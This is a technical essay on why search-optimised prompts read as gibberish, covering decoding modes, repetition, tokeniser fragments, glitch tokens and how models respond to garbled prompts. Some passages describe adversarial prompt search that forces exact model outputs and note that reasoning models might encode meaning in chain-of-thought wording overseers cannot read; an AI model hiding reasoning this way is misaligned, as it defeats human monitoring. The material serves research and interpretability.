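A prompt made of ordinary words can still work in an unexpected way. In one task, the program had to rewrite a sentence in a story about a healthcare plan so that experts would find the plan "rash" instead of "sound". The program wrote "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." The model apparently switched to the medical meaning of "rash". The odd wording makes this switch easy to notice, but a smoother sentence about shingles might have hidden it.

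A fluency penalty does not necessarily make prompts more informative either. Cardoso and colleagues had three people rate how clearly prompts showed the pattern behind each of 60 features. Adding a penalty to GCG did not significantly change the ratings. Without the penalty, prompts that activated a feature more strongly tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.65), and those that activated it more strongly than every example from real text were nearly always interpretable. The raters had seen an explanation and examples of each feature, so they had to recognise a pattern, which is easier than discovering one. Even so, a prompt can be unreadable as a sentence and still clearly show which words matter.

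### The natural-language prior

Some language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) explain in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that people can usually read it because training to predict human writing gives a model a "natural language prior", so its words should mean roughly what they mean to people. They expect a text to be understandable if training directly rewards it for resembling human writing or for looking good to people, and if other training incentives are weak in comparison.

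A search by likelihood alone meets neither condition. The model has learned to predict human writing, but the search program writes the prompt, and the search loss doesn't reward prompts for resembling human writing. The reverse models and the BayesPrompt sampler produce more readable prompts because they draw their words from models of human text.

Reasoning models are an intermediate case, because they also go through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for solving problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think reinforcement learning has so far shaped chains of thought less than the initial training on text, but much more of it could make the chains harder to understand. They suggest testing for this by replacing a chain of thought with a paraphrase. If the model then solves fewer problems, it may have been using something in the wording that people do not see. But an unfamiliar style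 can also lower performance, so in an earlier experiment of this kind, researchers first trained the model a little on the paraphrased text.

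## How length shapes the most probable text

The text with the highest prior, called the mode, is usually not the most readable, even though adding the prior to a search makes its prompts more readable. The mode is often empty, and searches for highly probable text tend to produce repetition. Both results follow largely from how probabilities change with length.

### The most probable sequence and the typical ones

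If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, because heads is the more likely result of each toss. This sequence has a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so it will almost certainly never occur. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, and their combined probability is about 8%. The number of heads falls between 50 and 70 about 97% of the time.

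Information theorists call a sequence typical if its average negative log-probability per step is close to the entropy, the average of that value over everything the source produces. The coin's entropy is 0.67 per toss. The all-heads sequence averages only 0.51, so it is too predictable to be typical. As sequences get longer, nearly all the probability falls on typical ones. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) extends this result to language models and shows that their typical outputs are a vanishing share of all grammatical strings.

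In an example from Aboulalaâ, the most probable next word has a probability of 0.45 at every step. A program that draws each word at random according to these probabilities would pick the top word ten times in a row only about once in 2,900 tries. Aboulalaâ explains that aiming for the single most probable text makes sense only if anything short of an exact match is worthless.

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) measured how far human writing is from the text a model finds most probable. They gave GPT-2 Large the openings of web documents and had it continue them using different methods. Continuations from beam search, which keeps several candidates at each step, had a perplexity of 1.48. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38, and text made by sampling every token from the model's probabilities had 22.73. A perfect model's random samples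 would match human text, so the gap between sampled and human text is a fault in the model, which gives too much total probability to unsuitable tokens. The gap between human text and beam search need not be a fault. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, which makes their writing less predictable.

Chat systems now draw tokens at random, usually after discarding the least probable ones, and by 2026 they had stopped using beam search, according to Aboulalaâ. Their users therefore rarely see anything close to the most probable text.

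### Why the mode is often empty

The coin experiment always has 100 tosses, but a text can be any length. Models mark the end of a text with a special token and assign it a probability at every step, like any other token. Each token multiplies the text's probability by a number below one, while the probability of an empty text is just the probability of ending immediately.

Suppose a model gives the empty text a probability of 1 in 10,000 and each token of a good translation a probability of one half. A 13-token translation then has a probability of 1 in 8,192, which makes it more probable than the empty text, but a 14-token translation is less probable, at 1 in 16,384.

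Beam search can miss the mode, so finding it reliably requires an exact search. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, made this practical for translation. Adding words to a partial translation can only lower its probability, so their program drops any partial translation that is already less probable than the best finished one. They ran it on 2,169 English news sentences with an English-to-German model. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, including almost all of those longer than 40 tokens. The score for overlap with human translations fell from 30.3 with beam search to 2.1 with exact search. Beam search had produced usable translations partly because it failed to find the mode for more than half of the sentences.

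Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, applied exact search to a wider range of models, including LLaMA-7B, then a recent open model, Alpaca and Guanaco. The last two are versions of LLaMA-7B further trained on instructions and replies.

| Model | Task | Inputs with an empty mode |
|---|---|---|
| Stahlberg and Byrne's standard model | English to German | 51.8% |
| Stahlberg and Byrne's larger model | English to German | 25.8% |
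| MarianMT | Chinese to English | 57.7% |
| GPT-2, further trained on stories | Last sentence of a story | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | Following instructions | 70.7% |
| Alpaca | Following instructions | 16% |
| Guanaco | Following instructions | 7.7% |

An empty reply was LLaMA-7B's most probable single reply to 70.7% of the prompts. Its typical probability was still only about 1 in 9,000, so a user drawing replies at random would hardly ever get one. The percentage is lower for Alpaca and Guanaco, probably because their additional training data always contained full replies.

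Some modes were bad in other ways. Alpaca's most probable reply to 46 of 1,000 prompts was a placeholder meaning "no output". Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt. When LLaMA-7B's mode was not empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with a single answer.

### How a perfect model could have a bad mode

Stahlberg and Byrne treat the empty translations as a serious error in the model. Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfectly trained model could have such modes. Suppose a task has N good outputs, all equally common, but a small share ε of the training examples contain one of M bad outputs instead, also equally common. A perfect model reproduces these rates:

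probability of each good output = (1 − ε) / N

probability of each bad output = ε / M

A bad output is more probable than any good one when ε/M > (1 − ε)/N, which rearranges to

ε > M / (M + N)

A very short sentence might have 10 bad translations and 20 good ones, which puts the threshold at 10/30, or one third. Only a terrible translation dataset would have that many bad examples. But the abstract of a scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ good versions, and with 10 bad ones the threshold falls to 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion were bad, each bad abstract would have a probability of 10⁻¹³ and each good one about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The mode would be bad, even though only about one in a trillion randomly drawn abstracts would be.

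Yoshida and colleagues call these bad outputs low-entropy distractors because there are so few of them, which is the only reason they are the most probable individual texts. If this explanation is right, the most probable output should be bad more often when an input has more good outputs. Their translation results fit this. For longer source sentences, the model gave the empty translation a lower probability, but the empty translation was more often the most probable output, presumably because the number of good translations grew faster than that probability fell.

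A comparison of two tasks also supports the explanation. In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) trained the same network design to translate and to correct grammar. A faulty sentence usually has only a few sensible corrections, and the most probable one had about 40% of the total probability on average. Searching more widely didn't make the corrections worse, and a beam search with more than ten candidates always found the most probable one. In translation, quality dropped sharply with wide searches, and even a search with 500 candidates missed the most probable translation for over a fifth of the sentences. The tasks differ in other ways, since a correction mostly copies its input, but within translation, too, the sentences that human translators had rendered most differently were harder to search, even compared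 with others of similar length.

Real models may still contain errors. Yoshida and colleagues attribute the empty story endings to model error, because the model gave an empty ending a probability of 4 or 5 in 10,000 even though the stories were clean. They suspect the error was left over from GPT-2's original training. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) reports that many researchers attribute the damage from wider searches to a bias towards short sentences, while others attribute it to network design or training.

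The mode can also be better than typical text. In another of Yoshida and colleagues' examples, writers misspell each word of a 100-word story with a probability of 0.1. A typical story has about ten errors and only one in 38,000 has none, yet the most probable individual stories are the ones without errors.

### The most probable text of a given length

If distractors hide good text, excluding them should uncover it. Yoshida and colleagues did this by searching for the most probable output with an exact number of tokens. These are some results for a Chinese headline that the human translator rendered as "Thailand Bomb Blasts At Tourist Hotspots Kill Four":

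| Required length | Most probable translation | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Any | (empty) | −7.91 |
| 4 tokens | Four people died | −9.22 |
| 8 tokens | In Thailand, four people died. | −10.37 |
| 12 tokens | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. | −9.60 |

The full sentence is more probable than the vaguer eight-token one, so a longer text is not always less probable. The full sentence is only about five times less probable than the empty text.

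With enough tokens, the results were almost always fluent and relevant, including all 30 in a random sample of story endings. But the required length has to suit the content. At eight tokens, a headline about a football result broke off before the score, as "Irish Super Football League: Finn Harper". Requiring too many tokens can cause padding. The most probable translation of one short sentence was "Now I'm your family.", and the search at 12 tokens returned the same sentence between two hash signs.

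This evidence comes from two fairly small models, MarianMT and the GPT-2 trained on stories. The outputs were at most 12 tokens long, because exact search becomes very slow when it has to reach a fixed length. Stahlberg and Byrne had run a related test on longer translations. Many translations were still far too short when they only had to be at least a quarter as long as the source. With translations required to match the human translation's length, exact search scored slightly higher than beam search (37.9 against 37.0) on the half of the sentences for which it finished in time.

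Fixing the length would not stop LLaMA-7B from repeating the prompt, so Yoshida and colleagues tried the more general condition that the reply be good. They trained a classifier to predict whether an unfinished reply would turn out well, and added the log of the predicted probability to the beam search score. Human raters preferred the resulting replies in 55% of cases and the ordinary beam search replies in 30.5%. The search was approximate, so it doesn't show what the most probable good reply looks like.

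### Why searches for probable text repeat themselves

In experiments by Holtzman and colleagues, 28.94% of the beam search texts ended in a loop, compared with 0.28% of the human-written texts. Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token, produced loops in 73.66% of texts. In one example, GPT-2 Large was given a news story about unicorns found in the Andes to continue. Beam search with 32 candidates soon began repeating the name of Mexico's national university and never stopped. With 64 or more candidates, it ended the text immediately.

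Empty texts keep the product of probabilities high by avoiding extra factors, and loops do so by adding factors close to one. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured how quickly repeated text becomes predictable by feeding a model the same sentence up to 100 times in a row and recording the probability of each token in every copy. Over 90% of the tokens were more probable in the first repetition than in the original sentence, and the probabilities kept rising with each copy until they levelled off. This happened even with strings of random tokens, though ordinary sentences reached higher probabilities.

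The model was trained on Wikipedia articles, in which a sentence almost never directly repeats the one before it. Xu and colleagues suggest that it learned a shortcut of copying whatever followed the same words earlier in the text. Copying is often useful because names and set phrases recur in real documents. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) reports that across five datasets, models trained on more repetitive text also generated more repetitive text.

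Repetition also depends on how much the input determines the output. *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition* (2022) gave translation models only part of the source sentence, and repetition increased considerably as that part shrank. Wider beam searches reduced repetition, probably because they returned shorter sentences, which have less room for loops. Holtzman and colleagues give the same explanation for a similar pattern in GPT-2.

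Newer models still loop. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave open reasoning models competition mathematics problems and counted a response as looping if the same 30-token passage appeared at least 20 times. With little or no randomness in the choice of tokens, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and a related model with 32 billion looped in 37%. More randomness largely removed the loops. Models also repeat themselves in ordinary text generation. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), 6.8% of texts that models wrote without the usual chat format were degenerate, often with long repeated phrases.

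Some of the looping comes from what a model has failed to learn. Pipis and colleagues found that a small model looped in 30% of its responses, while the larger model whose reasoning it was trained to imitate looped in only 4%. They use a simplified case to show how this could happen. Suppose the larger model takes the correct next step with a probability of 0.7 and goes back to the start with a probability of 0.3. A smaller model that can't distinguish the correct step from four wrong ones splits the 0.7 equally, giving each of the five a probability of 0.14. Going back is now the most probable choice, so greedy decoding chooses it every time. As with low-entropy distractors, one option is the most probable because the others divide their probability, but here they divide it because the model can't identify the correct step, not because there are many good answers.

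### What dividing by length fixes

Translation programs often correct for length by dividing each candidate's log-probability by its number of tokens, which amounts to choosing the candidate with the lowest perplexity. An empty text with a log-probability of −9.2 then scores −9.2, while a 14-token translation with a log-probability of −9.7 scores about −0.7, so the program chooses the translation.

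Stahlberg and Byrne adapted their exact search to this rule. On the sentences where the search finished, the rule raised the average length from 74% to 103% of the human translations' length, and the overlap score from 27.2 to 36.4. Exact search with the rule still scored lower than ordinary beam search without it, which reached 37.0 despite being an incomplete search.

Dividing by length does not help with bad text of normal length. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a translation model that copies its input with a probability of one in a billion. For long enough inputs, the copy will be more probable than any individual translation. Because the copy is about as long as a real translation, dividing by length hardly changes which one ranks higher.

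Dividing log-probability by length can also favor repetition. Suppose a ten-token sentence has a perplexity of 12, and each token in a further copy has a probability of 0.95. The total log-probability is about −25 for one copy and −29 for ten, so the single sentence is more probable. Dividing by length gives −2.5 for one copy and −0.29 for ten, which ranks the repeated text far higher.

### Length in the search for prompts

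Yoshida and colleagues found fluent text at fixed lengths, but prompt searches such as GCG also fix the number of tokens and their results are garbled. Yoshida's search maximised the probability of the text itself, so every token had to be probable where it stood. GCG maximises only the probability of a target output, so the prompt's own tokens need not be probable. Maximising a text's own probability therefore produces empty or repetitive text, while choosing a few prompt tokens to maximise a target's probability tends to produce garbled text.

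Target length still matters in prompt search, because each target token adds a factor to P(a|q). In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) used GCG to find 20-token prompts that make open chat models reply with a given text. Their targets included news headlines and the first sentences of Wikipedia articles and business emails. They counted a prompt as successful if the model's reply under greedy decoding contained the exact target.

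| Model | Wikipedia | News | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 66% | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna 13B | 71% | 44% | 35% |
| LLaMA-2 Chat 7B | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| LLaMA-2 Chat 13B | 30% | 13% | 13% |

For targets of up to ten tokens, the success rate was 91% with Vicuna 7B and 71% with LLaMA-2 Chat 7B. For targets of more than 22 tokens, it was below 20% and 10%, respectively. A constant risk of error per token would cause a much smaller drop, from 91% at ten tokens to about 80% at 24. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that a garbled prompt mainly influences the first few tokens of the reply. A longer target may also contain more names and details that the prompt has to supply.

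Predictable targets seem to be easier to elicit. The collections with lower average perplexity had higher success rates, but this compares only four collections, and Cherepanova and Zou found no clear trend among individual targets. Their test with random strings of tokens as targets is more convincing, because fewer than 3% of those searches succeeded. Part of the reason is that each prompt leads to only one reply under greedy decoding, so 20-token prompts can't produce more than a tiny fraction of all random strings longer than 20 tokens. Ordinary sentences avoid this limit because the model can predict much of each sentence from its beginning.

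Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised the success rate for LLaMA-2 Chat 7B from 40% to 67% on Wikipedia sentences and from 29% to 47% on headlines. The extra tokens give the search more ways to influence the reply, although some may end up as filler.

A short prompt length probably also favours keywords over sentences. In an invented example, each word about the topic lowers the loss by 2, and each grammatical word such as "the" or "about" lowers it by 0.3. With six slots, a sentence with three words of each kind lowers the loss by 6.9, while six topic words lower it by 12. With 12 slots but only six useful topic words, the other slots can hold grammatical words, which lower the loss a little further. The longer prompt could then be a sentence, but extra slots also add far more garbled candidates than readable ones, so the best prompt might still be garbled.

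The prompts Cherepanova and Zou found look like packed keywords in places. The prompt for an email sentence asking for help announcing a unique new product included "uniqueNEW announaching product" and "thank". Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", although those words never appeared in the target sentences. One such word conveys much about the style of the expected text, which a normal request would need several words to describe.

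However, prompts shared only about two of their 20 tokens with the target on average, and those that shared more were not significantly more successful. This count misses related words such as "wiki", but the shared tokens leave most of each prompt unexplained. Cherepanova and Zou did not compare keyword lists with sentences of the same length, which would be the direct test.

For Wikipedia sentences, Vicuna 7B gave each target token a typical probability of 0.91 after a readable request to repeat the target and 0.77 after the garbled prompt. The readable request worked better, but the 20-token limit had excluded it for long targets. With LLaMA-2 Chat 7B, the garbled prompt worked better, at 0.55 compared with 0.15 for the readable request. The length limit therefore can't be the only reason that garbled prompts work better than readable ones.

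Adding the prior to the loss brings back the preference for short text if the prompt's length can also vary during the search. At a perplexity of 30, each extra prompt token must make the target 30 times as probable to be worth including. If a short answer already has a probability of 0.01, even making it certain would justify only one more token. A search for the single best prompt might therefore return a fragment of a question. The BayesPrompt sampler avoids this because it doesn't look for the best prompt. If it runs long enough, most of its prompts should be typical of the posterior, including in length.

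## Rare tokens, word fragments and mixed languages in optimised prompts

Optimised prompts contain broken words, code symbols and letters from other scripts, which packing in keywords would not explain. The search program chooses these from a vocabulary in which many tokens are not words and most are rare in ordinary text.

### How a vocabulary of fragments comes about

Most current models have a vocabulary made by byte-pair encoding, which Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe in *GlitchPatch*. The procedure starts with single characters or bytes. It finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large collection of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. A program called a tokeniser then splits new text by applying the same joins in the same order.

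Suppose a tiny collection contains "star" six times, "art" four times, "start" three times and "stop" once. The letters "a" and "r" are adjacent 13 times, so the first new token is "ar". The next tokens are "st" (10 times), "star" (9 times) and "art" (4 times). The tokeniser now splits "start" into "star" and "t", and "cart" into "c" and "art". It forms tokens only from these counts, so "cart" contains the token "art" even though the two words are unrelated in meaning.

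The intermediate pieces stay in the vocabulary. In Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from 2026, "rastructure" is a token because it is a step in building "Infrastructure". The tokeniser uses the longer token when the full word occurs, so "rastructure" rarely appears on its own. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* report, the company's open models have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, which is large enough to include many such pieces.

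For the model, "rastructure" is a single token with its own embedding, just like "books". A fragment's embedding depends on the training texts it appeared in, so "cules" may be linked to molecules even without the first half of the word, while a reader has to guess. The search program picks tokens directly from the vocabulary, so it can start a prompt with the end of a word, which ordinary text almost never does.

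### A prompt taken apart

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, used the same kind of search that had produced the string about star formation. For the request "Construct a web address for a book recommendation website." and the small open model Pythia-1.4B, it returned this:

> onas books auored A gateway URL:** EzAzureongeOm orn Yorker OKnote?).

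They list "URL", ":\*\*" and "?)." as single tokens. The other divisions in this table are guesses from the spelling.

| Piece | Kind | What a reader might recognise |
|---|---|---|
| onas | Fragment | The end of "Jonas" |
| books | English word | The subject of the request |
| au, ored | Fragments | "authored" without the "th" |
| A, gateway | English words | An entrance, or a link between networks |
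| URL | Abbreviation | A web address |
| :\*\* | Formatting code | The end of a bold label in Markdown, a notation for formatting text |
| Ez, Azure | Fragment and name | Microsoft's cloud service, or a colour |
| onge, Om, orn | Fragments | Parts of words such as "sponge" and "born" |
| Yorker | Part of a name | "New Yorker" |
| OK, note | English words | Two words without a space |
| ?). | Punctuation | The end of a question in brackets |

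A reader who knows the request can make sense of about half of this prompt. Anyone who has written Markdown can also see that "URL:\*\*" looks like the end of a bold label, which a web address usually follows. This seemingly random fragment may therefore be one of the more meaningful parts of the prompt.

The string about star formation also mixes languages. "Efect", which an English speaker may take for a misspelling, is Romanian for "effect" and the beginning of the Spanish "efecto". The Cyrillic letters "тик" end Russian words such as "политик" (politician). A model uses one vocabulary for all the languages in its training text, and words with the same meaning can have similar effects inside it, as "example" and "ejemplo" do for the neuron in Pythia 12B. A search that ignores fluency can therefore combine tokens from several languages.

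### The bird name that an image generator understood

Word fragments can also convey meaning inside made-up words. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) reported that the image generator DALL-E 2 drew birds for the prompt "Apoploe vesrreaitais". They took this string from garbled writing in one of the generator's own pictures, rather than searching for it with gradients, and suggested that the generator had a hidden vocabulary.

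A simpler explanation is that the tokeniser splits the unfamiliar name into pieces such as "apo" and "plo". These also begin Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of the swift and weaver bird families, and captions of bird photographs often include Latin names. This is plausible, but "apo" begins many other words, and the whole string looks like a Latin species name, which might be enough to suggest an animal.

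Millière (2022) tested the idea more directly in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*. He built "uccoisegeljaros" from pieces of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds (uccelli, oiseaux, Vögel, pájaros), and DALL-E 2 also drew birds for this word. Most readers can't work out what it means, though someone who knows those languages might.

### Unreadable prompts made of whole words

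In 2025, Melamed and colleagues tested whether a vocabulary of whole words instead of fragments would make optimised prompts readable. They trained a small model with a vocabulary of 46,137 words on TinyStories, a collection of computer-written stories that a three-year-old should understand.

The prompt the search found for "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas goat Jazz Tom" and ends "waved glanced dancers." Nearly every word is familiar, but the prompt makes no sense. The prompt for a sentence about Bob showing a picture he had printed is similar, though it contains the related words "display", "colours" and "page". Word fragments are therefore not the only reason prompts are hard to read.

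The optimised prompts often matched the original sentences only loosely. Melamed and colleagues kept the 2,043 of 5,000 prompts that had a KL divergence of at most 10. At that limit, a typical continuation is about 22,000 times less probable after the optimised prompt than after the original. A better search might have found more readable prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that the best prompt made of whole words is unreadable.

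### How common the tokens are

Ordinary text uses a few words very often and most words very rarely. Zipf's law describes this pattern. If r is a word's rank, with 1 for the most common word, then

frequency of the word ≈ C / r

where C is a constant. If the most common word makes up 6% of a text, the second makes up about 3%, the tenth 0.6% and the hundredth 0.06%. On a graph with logarithmic scales for both rank and frequency, these points form a straight line.

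Melamed and colleagues had the training text for the story model and for Pythia-1.4B, so they could compare it with the original and optimised prompts. The training text and the original prompts roughly followed a straight line. The optimised prompts did not, because they had fewer very frequent tokens than the law predicts. They also relied more on tokens that were rare in the training text.

Normalised entropy summarises the difference in one number. Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally common, and dividing by that maximum gives a scale from 0 to 1. For example, four tokens with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 have an entropy of 1.75 bits. The maximum for four tokens is 2 bits, so the normalised entropy is 0.875.

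| Model | Original prompts | Optimised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Story model with whole words | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.80 | 0.93 |

The optimised prompts are much closer to an even spread over tokens than ordinary text is, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the search favours rare tokens. Under Zipf's law, the 100 most common tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 would make up about 45% of ordinary text, and the rarer half of the vocabulary only about 6%. Picking tokens uniformly at random would give one of the top 100 only 0.2% of the time, and one from the rarer half 50% of the time.

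GCG starts from arbitrary tokens and its loss doesn't reward common ones, so its prompts would contain mostly rare tokens even if rarity made no difference to the search. The published figures compare optimised prompts with natural text, so they can't show whether the search favours rare tokens or just doesn't favour common ones. The right comparison is with prompts made of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary.

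### Tokens that models barely saw in training

Some tokens are so rare that models handle them badly. Rumbelow and Watkins discovered the best-known examples in early 2023 while grouping tokens by their embeddings. The same odd strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", repeatedly appeared among the tokens nearest the centres of unrelated groups.

They then prompted a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of its 50,257 tokens and retried the few thousand failures with ChatGPT, which left 374 problem tokens. ChatGPT repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182", while the GPT-3 model responded to "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk." They classed 241 of the 374 as merely confused. Many of these were fragments like "ignty", which ChatGPT completed to "sovereignty".

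The accepted explanation is that the tokeniser's vocabulary was built from one collection of text and the model was trained on another. The tokeniser's collection seems to have included online-shop databases, game logs and Reddit threads, much of which the developers probably left out of the models' training data. For example, the programmer Willison noted in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that this token may come from the name of a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum about counting. In June 2023, GPT-4 still misread it as "jndl" or "JDL".

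A model has few chances to learn the embedding of a token that rarely occurs in training. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) suggest that such embeddings stay close to their random starting values. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) also attributes the problem to tokens occurring too rarely for the model to learn a stable embedding. Byte-pair encoding probably adds to the problem. The token "InstoreAndOnline" is part of the longer token "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", so training text that contains the longer string may never use the shorter token.

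In the follow-up, the smallest GPT-2 was given three examples of copying, then repeated only 18 of 85 odd tokens but 89 of 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits. GPT-J, a larger open model, repeated 17 of the odd tokens and all of the nonsense strings. A model can therefore easily copy a string that is meaningless to people, as long as its tokens are familiar.

### Finding such tokens, and how common they are now

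Making a model repeat every token in its vocabulary takes a lot of computation, so researchers have developed shortcuts. Land and Bartolo compare each token's embedding with those of tokens known to be unused. *MUTANT* (2025) applies this by adding dummy tokens that never occur in training and looking for real tokens with similar embeddings. It found far fewer such tokens when the last tenth of the vocabulary could include phrases of several words. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* describes methods including GlitchHunter, which looks for dense clusters of embeddings, and GlitchMiner, which uses gradients to find tokens that make the model's next prediction as uncertain as possible.

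*What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* uses the sizes of embeddings to infer what was in the training text. A commenter warns that many other factors also affect an embedding's size.

Newer models still have problem tokens. In *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, Willison (2025) gives the example of " Nameeee", which the models variously mistook for emoji or a mathematical expression. In October 2026, Tang and colleagues published tests of every token in ten open models. A token counted as a glitch token if the model failed to repeat it, spell it out or count its characters. These are the results for five of the models:

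| Model | Vocabulary | Failed to repeat | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 9.6% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 9.1% | 17.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 8.3% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 6.8% | 11.9% |

Some of these failures reflect the smaller Llama model's weaker abilities rather than under-training, since the larger one has the same vocabulary but fails on far fewer tokens. The results also don't show that the problem has grown since 2023. Rumbelow and Watkins found 374 problem tokens that year, or 0.7% of the vocabulary, but their test was more lenient because it ignored differences in capital letters and quotation marks.

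Tang and colleagues could often repair the failures by spelling the same text with other tokens. One model described "fortawesome", a single token, as a game about building forts, but correctly described "fort awesome" as an icon library. On average, replacing a glitch token with a well-chosen sequence of normal tokens fixed 85% of cases without changing the text or the model. This suggests that the particular token, rather than the text, usually caused the failure.

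They also cite a report about Claude Opus 5 as evidence that glitch tokens persist, but the report seems to describe a different problem. The prompt in *Opus 5 Glitch Text* is the words "see the below" and a dash, none of which is rare. The post suggests that the model treats the prompt as unfinished and fills in what is missing.

### Does the search prefer poorly trained tokens?

Melamed and colleagues suggest that optimised prompts contain rare tokens because these tokens may be under-trained and so give a stronger signal during the search. They do not test this, and nobody seems to have shown it.

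The formula GCG uses to shortlist replacements, (e′ − e) · ∇L, gives a reason for doubt. It is linear in the replacement's embedding e′, so a token located exactly at the mean of all the embeddings gets the average estimate and would almost never be among the best 256 in a vocabulary of 50,000.

In GPT-J, many of the odd tokens lie almost at the centre, at a distance of about 0.06 compared with an average of 1.00, so the formula should rank them near the middle. But in the largest GPT-2, Rumbelow and Watkins found the odd tokens among the farthest from the centre, at about 3.3 compared with an average of 1.8. The formula could rank them very high or very low there, depending on the direction of the gradient. If under-training affects the search, the effect probably differs between models.

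GlitchMiner shows that a gradient search can find glitch tokens, but its search is for tokens that make the model uncertain. A prompt search has almost the opposite goal, which is to make one particular text very probable. A token with a nearly random embedding might do this by luck, but it carries little learned information about that text.

The model whose tokens are whole words also fits this suggestion poorly. Its vocabulary came from the same stories as its training text, so it shouldn't have the mismatch that produced " SolidGoldMagikarp", yet its optimised prompts used rarer words than the originals. Under-training could still be the cause, because a word that occurs only a few times in the stories could have a poor embedding.

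Rare words may be more useful in prompts because they are more specific, as "URL" is more specific than "the". To test whether under-training explains the rare tokens instead, an experimenter could exclude the tokens that Land and Bartolo's method identifies as under-trained and repeat the search. If the loss stayed about the same, poorly trained embeddings would not be the main reason for the rare tokens.

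### Rare tokens in a model's own reasoning

Rare tokens can also appear in text that a model writes. Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tracked the share of rare tokens in the responses of ZAYA1-8B, a small reasoning model from the company Zyphra, while training it with reinforcement learning (*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*). A rise in that share often came before other signs of failure, so they used it as an early warning of gibberish.

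The researchers tracked rare tokens by measuring the share of tokens whose vocabulary numbers were in the highest 10%, 5%, 2% and 1%. Byte-pair encoding adds common pairs first, so a high number often means a rare token. This measure takes almost no computation, but it is rough because a high number can also belong to an ordinary character or word in a language that was less common in the tokeniser's training text. A rising share could therefore mean that the model is switching languages.

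Some reasoning models mix languages. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that the open models R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters before giving a coherent final answer. Claude models' reasoning was notably more legible.

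## What a model takes from an unreadable prompt

To find out which tokens in an optimised prompt affect a model's output, researchers remove, replace or reorder tokens and check whether the output changes.

Rakotonirina and colleagues did all three. They searched for ten-token prompts that reproduce a model's continuation of a Wikipedia passage, and found 2,473 for Pythia-1.4B, 208 for Pythia-6.9B and 500 for OLMo-1B, another open model. Their 2024 preprint covers these three models. The version published in November 2025 covers six and reaches the same main conclusions.

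### Removable tokens, fillers and keywords

A program removed tokens from each prompt as long as the continuation stayed exactly the same. It could shorten about 60% of the prompts for the two smaller models, by 1.9 tokens on average, and 73% of those for Pythia-6.9B, by 2.6 tokens. Because the search fixes the prompt length, it probably leaves some surplus tokens. In the other 40% of prompts for the smaller models, removing any single token changed the continuation.

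Rakotonirina and colleagues divide the remaining tokens into keywords, which are at least loosely related in meaning to the continuation, and fillers. An unrelated token can replace a filler without any effect, but the prompt stops working if the filler is deleted. One guess is that a filler matters only because it keeps the tokens on either side of it a certain distance apart.

The last token has the strongest effect on the continuation and often leads into it as naturally as in ordinary writing. One garbled prompt ends in "exceedingly", and the model continues with "difficult to keep track of everything." Another ends in "humid", and the model continues with "tropical climate of the Caribbean." This makes sense because the model predicts the first word of the continuation from its internal state at the last token. If that word is wrong, the rest is unlikely to match.

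The published version adds that human experts can reliably identify a prompt's most influential tokens afterwards. So the prompts are not completely opaque, although an expert could probably do fairly well by always choosing the last token.

### A prompt about *The Lion King*

One of the prompts is

> Off"arn careers Birmingham lion2005 ballet Barry starred

and the model continues it with "in the West End production of The Lion King." The spelling suggests that the ten tokens are "Off", a quotation mark, "arn", "careers", "Birmingham", "lion", "2005", "ballet", "Barry" and "starred".

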